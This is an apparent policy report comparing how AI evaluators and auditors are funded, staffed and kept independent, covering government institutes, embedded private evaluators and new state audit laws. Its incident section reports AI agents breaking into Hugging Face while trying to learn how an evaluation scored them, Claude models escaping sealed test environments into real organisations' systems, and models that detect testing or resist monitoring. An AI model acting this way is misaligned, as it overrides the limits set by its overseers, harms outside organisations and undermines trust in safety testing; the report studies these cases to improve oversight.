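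The White House had requested $27 million for 2027, more than the bill offers. The Institute for Progress estimates that this would fund a limited version of the centre, which would cost $26 million, but that the centre would need $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's own AI plan.

### Pay and recruitment

The British institute exceeds normal civil service pay by adding an allowance for technical skill. At the top of its scale, an allowance of £76,230 more than doubles the base salary of £68,770. The total is still worth almost exactly the same in dollars as the top of the ordinary American federal scale, so the institute's success in hiring is hard to explain by its top salaries alone. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over $1 million a year, so both governments offer their best candidates less than a fifth of what they could get there.

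Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the US centre has trouble recruiting people who could easily make more in the private sector. He wants them to come for "tours of duty". Short stays make the pay cut easier to accept, but in Gailmard and Patty's model an official who expects to leave soon has less reason to learn skills that are useful only in government. She may also be testing AI models made by a company she hopes to work for next.

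The EU's trouble hiring in 2025 had as much to do with its rules as with its salaries. Staff have to be EU citizens, and officials felt some pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Recruitment took several months, so some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The British institute could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute that year.

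The AI Office has since filled some gaps. It appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and it can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. It isn't clear whether the 140 that Virkkunen had counted a month earlier included them. Counts of the safety unit's staff range from 36 to more than 40, far below the 200 that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, considered the minimum for the compliance and safety units together.

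The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more enforcement posts for 2027. One of the specialisms listed is game-theoretic modelling of regulation, which could include the office's own incentives. The posts depend on the next budget, and contracts last one year, though the office can extend them to six years in total. That may be too little job security to persuade an engineer with other offers to specialise in the office's work.

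### The US centre's independence

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, who heads the centre's parent agency, became acting director, but the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

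The centre also became less open. In May the Commerce Department deleted a website section about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Outsiders now have little chance of noticing what the centre's tests miss. By the logic of Leaver's model, secrecy could also make the centre more cautious about criticizing a developer that can complain.

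In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The former officials did not describe a case in which this had happened.

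Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre had little influence while it was further away. When the government blocked two Anthropic models, the people with influence were mostly the president's advisers and cabinet members. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. An evaluator whose results reach the president may also find it easier to keep staff who want their work to matter.

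The British institute is close to the head of government too. According to Computer Weekly, a minister confirmed in July that it would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Closeness may therefore be less of a problem than a lack of protection for unwelcome findings. The American bill would write the centre's role into law, which would make the centre harder to abolish, but the government could still tell it to withhold its results.

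### How the EU has used its powers

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their models' hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, but both companies knew they soon would.

The office sent two sets of formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set as covering the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

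By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

If the answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building the secure environments it needs to test the most advanced models.

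Several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders asking that the Commission follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans. They also wanted the Commission to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties under the law depend on companies' own declarations.

The same law deters lying more effectively when the AI Office can test models. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine of 3 percent is €600 million, and a false answer about its safeguards would let it release a model early and earn an extra €100 million. If the office can only read the answer and has a 5 percent chance of spotting the lie, the expected fine is €30 million, so lying is profitable. If the office can test the model and has a 50 percent chance of discovering the lie, the expected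 fine is €300 million, which is more than the developer would gain.

### What the evaluators have found

The British institute has the strongest public record. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before their release, and that it had used this access to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

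Developers' documents support the claim that the British institute finds vulnerabilities. A system card is a report that a developer publishes alongside a model, describing how it was tested and what went wrong. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from the US centre.

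The zero is weaker evidence against the US centre than it looks. The centre concentrates on threats to national security, and some of its findings may be too sensitive to publish. It also spends part of its time on foreign models, whose developers are unlikely to credit it in a system card. Developers also decide what goes into the cards. Listing flaws they have fixed helps them show that outsiders tested the model, but they have less reason to list flaws they haven't fixed.

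An evaluator's detection rate depends partly on how many times it can run each test, because AI models don't behave the same way every time. If a model breaks into a dummy company network in 5 percent of attempts, an evaluator that makes 10 attempts has a 60 percent chance of seeing no break-in. With 60 attempts, that chance falls below 5 percent.

The computing for extra attempts is comparatively cheap. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that expert staff and computers cleared for classified work are scarcer. Buying more computing without hiring more people to read the results might therefore leave many transcripts unread.

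### Did money make the difference?

The British institute has the most money and the best public record of findings, but a comparison of only three bodies is weak evidence that the money explains the record. If funding and findings were unrelated, the three would still rank in the same order on both about one time in six. They also differ in their hiring rules, political support, what they are supposed to test, and whether they may publish, among other things, and any of these differences could explain the UK's lead.

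An evaluator's success could also be a cause of its funding rather than a result, since a government is more willing to pay for an office that has already found something. This can't fully explain the UK's case, because the institute started with £100 million before it had tested anything, but it could help explain why its funding has lasted.

Changes within a single body are a little more informative. Congress gave the US centre the same $10 million in 2026 as in the two years before, so a budget cut can't explain why the centre stopped publishing its assessments that June. The EU AI Office began with several times the US centre's annual appropriation and later gained strong legal powers, but two years after its launch it was still building places to test models, so money and powers may take years to lead to tests.

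A fairer comparison would give the British and American evaluators the same model with hidden flaws and count how many each found. Repeating the test after Congress raised the American centre's budget would show whether its detection rate had improved, but another change in the meantime, such as a new director, might explain any improvement.

### A mandatory test with a deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress require the most capable models to be evaluated by the US centre before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a model. If the centre missed a legal deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to the centre's capacity, and would bind them least when the centre was busiest.

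Suppose the deadline is 30 days and the centre has two teams that each take 15 days to test a model, so it can test four models a month. If developers submit ten models over five months, two at a time, the centre can test them all. But developers race each other, and one release can bring forward several more. If all ten models arrive in the same month, the centre tests four and the other six are released untested. If its tests detect 60 percent of unsafe models, the centre catches 60 percent of them when submissions are spread out and 24 percent when they all arrive together.

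The centre could meet every deadline by testing each model for six days instead of 15. All ten models would then have been officially tested, and nobody outside the centre would see that the tests were shorter. Patent examiners granted more weak patents when they had less time, and a rushed AI evaluator would probably miss more hazards too.

OpenAI's proposal reasonably addresses part of this problem. The requirement would start only when the centre had enough expertise and capacity, and the deadline would prevent a slow agency from delaying a harmless model indefinitely. But a centre that had enough capacity at the start could fall behind as developers released more models, especially if its budget again stayed flat for three years.

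Khan suggests giving the centre a limited extension when it runs out of time. In the example, another 30 days would let it test eight of the ten models instead of four, and it would catch 48 percent of the unsafe ones.

The rule for missed deadlines also affects whether developers want the evaluator to have more money. Drug companies accepted user fees partly because a shortage of reviewers at the FDA cost them sales. Under OpenAI's proposal, a shortage of evaluators would cost a developer nothing. OpenAI has asked for more funding for the centre anyway, but a less cooperative developer would have no reason to. Days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail testing. If developers also had to wait for tests to finish before releasing a model, they would lose money whenever the evaluator was understaffed,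 and they might lobby Congress to fund more testers.

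## The record of private AI evaluators and the new audit rules

Private evaluators depend on developers even more than the British and American government centres do. Both need a developer's permission to access an unreleased model. Taxpayers fund the government centres, but a private evaluator may also depend on the developer for money, free computing or future contracts.

Most of these evaluators are small non-profits. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) mentions METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and quotes a computer scientist at Brown University as saying the problem, "as always, is money". Developers choose which evaluators to give access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between developers and evaluators as lopsided, with no uniform rules to correct it.

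### How developers engage evaluators

Until recently, developers often gave outside evaluators only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. A model can do harm inside the company long before it is released. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, and a test of the model alone can't show, for example, whether the company monitors every copy of it. The model may also detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did.

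In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his. Embedded evaluators have roughly the access of employees, so they can watch training, talk to staff and see how the company decides to release a model.

Anthropic began giving a team from METR this access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked that summer.

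OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, while the non-profits in Anthropic's planned pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture may well meet these criteria because it is so large, but it also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess.

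The letter's standard is stricter than Anthropic's, for good reason. Suppose a consulting firm has an evaluation contract worth $10 million and other business with the same developer worth $200 million. If an unwelcome report would make the firm 5 percentage points more likely to lose both, the report would cost it $10.5 million on average, more than the evaluation contract is worth. An evaluator with no other business with the developer would lose $500,000 on average.

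Evaluators that use their own money avoid this problem but may not be able to afford enough staff. METR's team at Anthropic has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Other security specialists quoted in the article are more enthusiastic.

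A small team's coverage can matter more than its skill. If six people can review a fifth of a company's risky work and recognise 80 percent of the problems in what they review, they find 16 percent of all problems. Perfect skill would raise that to 20 percent, while doubling the team could raise it to 32 percent.

Embedded evaluators also need the company's staff to speak openly. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe Balesni and Korbak may tell evaluators less. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

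### The accidents of 2026

Two sets of accidents happened during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber security evaluation. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had then entered the systems of real organisations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three organisations were affected and the misconfigured tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest test about three months later.

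METR investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside Redwood Research, another non-profit, and later began to look into Anthropic's accidents. In its August report on the attack, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation scored them rather than to steal the answers. This explanation is more specific than the usual one, that the agents were trying to cheat, and it matters for preventing a repeat because locking away the answers wouldn't have removed the motive.

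The investigation is good evidence that a private evaluator can reconstruct an accident when the developer cooperates, but not that the evaluator would have detected the danger beforehand. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of the model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo gains from this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is hard to dispute, since a test just before release can't prevent an accident during training.

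METR's investigation used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That is slightly more than the full cost of employing one technical worker at the US government's centre for a year. A developer with something to hide could provide less computing.

METR also used a model for this work from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. It might share that model's blind spots or, in the worst case, hide what it did. Nothing suggests that this happened, and people could check with fairly little effort by reading a random sample of the more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. If they read 1,000 and found 40 that mattered, of which the model had flagged 30, the model's detection rate would be about 75 percent.

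Honest, well-paid evaluators with better access and more computing power could still be wrong. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about behaviour outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that tests are getting less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

### Mandatory audits in Illinois

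Illinois has the first American law requiring frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor. The governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, and neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must have an audit every year, starting in 2028.

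Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but can't make the payment depend on the result. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It gets access to everything it reasonably needs, although the developer can require it to read documents on the premises and can restrict its note-taking.

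The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which mainly means publishing a safety framework and following it. The developer writes that framework and sets its own thresholds for danger. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, but it doesn't have to test a model. A developer could therefore get a clean report by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

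The developer also controls publication. It must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but it can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security from the copy. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so they may be unable to check whether the developer removed too much.

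Some of the details should help. The lead auditor has to sign the report, which must describe the methods used and the information reviewed. Skilled auditors can then build a reputation that other employers can see, which was one of the conditions under which ambition seemed to improve officials' work. The Act also protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities or to certain colleagues. But it doesn't cover reports to the outside auditor, so an employee in a position like Balesni's might have to rely on other laws.

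The developer pays any penalty, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in almost $1.4 million a day, so the largest first fine is less than a day's revenue. In the inspection game, a fine this small can't deter a violation that is worth more than $1 million to the developer, even if the auditor is certain to find it. Bad publicity or lawsuits under other laws, which the Act leaves in place, might deter it.

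The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that misses something. The state may also have trouble learning when this happens. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most of the term's definitions require deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably count only under a fourth definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a developer could argue that it didn't.

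### Optional audits in California and at the White House

California's Senate Bill 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a system for recognising good auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. By 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organizations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result.

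A developer might voluntarily hire a designated auditor because an audit can count in its favour in court, although it isn't conclusive under the law. An earlier version of the law would have shielded developers from some lawsuits. The agency must also create procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation, and the grounds it must consider include conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the auditor's competence. Missed hazards could be evidence of incompetence, but the law doesn't require the agency to look for them.

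A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An version of the bill from before its final passage, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, barred an auditor from assessing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. A March 2026 version, described in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, had the state handle reports of misconduct. A rule about past jobs wouldn't stop an auditor from favouring a company it hopes to work for next, which is what the patent examiners seem to have done.

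The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). As in Illinois, a company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as the company intended.

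The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026). Four weeks is enough to sign a contract, but probably not to compare several auditors' methods or recruit people who know how to test frontier models.

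Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain business from a rule requiring accreditation. Her question is still fair, because a company that picks its auditor, defines the auditor's task and faces no penalty can comply with very little scrutiny.

### Licensed verifiers

Some proposals would put Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets into practice by having the government license private verifiers. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman defend the idea in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*. Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach.

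The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Transformer reported that under an earlier draft, the US government's testing centre would have licensed the verifiers, but developers could have ignored the verifiers' recommendations. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. An Ohio bill would have courts presume that a verified developer took reasonable care unless someone proves otherwise.

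Legal protection gives developers a reason to buy verification, but not necessarily good verification. Suppose a developer expects to lose $50 million a year to lawsuits, and a certificate would halve that loss. The developer would pay up to $25 million for a certificate from any licensed verifier, and would prefer the verifier least likely to demand expensive changes. AI Frontiers also objects to letting developers select and pay their verifiers.

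Hadfield and Freedman answer that the government can revoke a licence if a verifier's plan proves misleading, its independence is compromised or its methods become obsolete. A verifier with an honest plan and modern methods could still miss a hazard through carelessness, and it is unclear whether it would then lose its licence. If the government reliably found the hazards that verifiers missed and revoked licences for missing them, the licence would work much like vigilant pay.

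### Liability insurance

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer would have to pay for some of the harm from a danger it missed, so it would have a reason to test carefully before setting a price. It would also have less reason than a hired auditor to win customers by being lenient.

Insurers can sometimes gain from safety measures that their customers would neglect. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but the owner gains nothing from their safety. A company that insures the whole street does gain, so it has more reason to pay for the improvement. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might fund a test that all of them could use.

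However, the insurer's incentive is limited by what it would have to pay. Suppose a better test would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, but the policy pays at most $1 billion. The test would save the insurer $5 million a year on average and the public $500 million. The insurer would buy the test for $2 million but not for $10 million.

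Hadfield and Freedman reply that insurers can't price the risk until the law makes clear who is liable for what. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* raises the more basic problem that insurers can't see which AI models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to price the risk but not to verify and reduce it. This experience comes mostly from insuring businesses that use technology. A handful of developers might be easier to inspect, especially if the law forced them to open their records to insurers.

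AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If insurers withdrew, an insurance mandate would leave the government to choose between letting developers operate uninsured, stopping them, or providing the cover and judging the risk itself.

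### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them from a fee on industry, and assign them to developers. This proposal comes closest to the reform of pollution audits in Gujarat. A developer couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work, because it wouldn't choose the auditor.

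The main weakness is that the fee would be optional. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, the dirtiest plants seemed especially likely not to submit one. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out of a voluntary clearinghouse, unless customers or courts treated staying out as a warning.

The proposal is partly a response to recent Supreme Court decisions that, in the federation's view, have made federal agencies less independent. But a federal clearinghouse could also come under political pressure, as the US testing centre has, and a government that controlled it might steer difficult auditors away from favoured companies. Random assignment would make this harder, but with only a few qualified evaluators, a developer would still often get the one it wanted.

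### The rules and proposals compared

| Rule or proposal | Who chooses the overseer? | Who pays? | Who back-checks? | What does a missed hazard cost the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Anthropic pays Accenture, but non-profits in planned pilots use their own money | Nobody | Reputation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Nobody | Reputation, and nothing under the Act |
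| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer may pay, whatever the result | Left open | Possibly its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Left to other laws and contracts | Left to other laws and contracts | Left open | Possibly its place on the register |
| White House accord | Developer | Left open, but probably the developer | Left open | Left open |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Government oversees them, but retesting is left open | Possibly its licence |
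| Mandatory insurance | Probably the developer | Developer, through premiums | Nobody, but claims reveal some misses | Compensation, up to the policy's limit |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through a fee | Government oversees auditors, but retesting is left open | Probably its accreditation |

The client pays the evaluator in Illinois's audits, Accenture's contract, and most of the plans for licensed verifiers. The same will probably be true under the accord, since the companies are doing the hiring. California allows client payment but doesn't require it. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for its work there, but it can still decide whom to invite next time.

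None of the rules or proposals pays a bounty for each hazard found. Illinois and California both forbid payments that depend on the result, which rules out bounties from the developer as well as bribes. Mandatory insurance comes closest to a vigilant incentive, because the insurer keeps its premium unless something goes wrong. A licence or designation could work the same way, but only if the state withdraws it when an evaluator misses hazards.

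Even with a fixed fee, an auditor still has a reason to want to be rehired. Suppose it makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years. If a critical report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to replace it, the report costs the auditor $1.5 million on average, even though its fee for the current year stays the same. A fixed term of several years would postpone this pressure, and having a third party assign auditors would mostly remove it.

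Illinois may already have a way to pay for back-checks. It charges large developers what is in effect a user fee to cover the cost of administering the Act, but the Act doesn't specify whether that cost could include repeating an auditor's work. The agency in charge deals mainly with emergencies and homeland security, so it would have to hire or borrow AI experts. If it borrowed them from private evaluators, it would have few to choose from, and many of those might already work for the developers it wanted to check.
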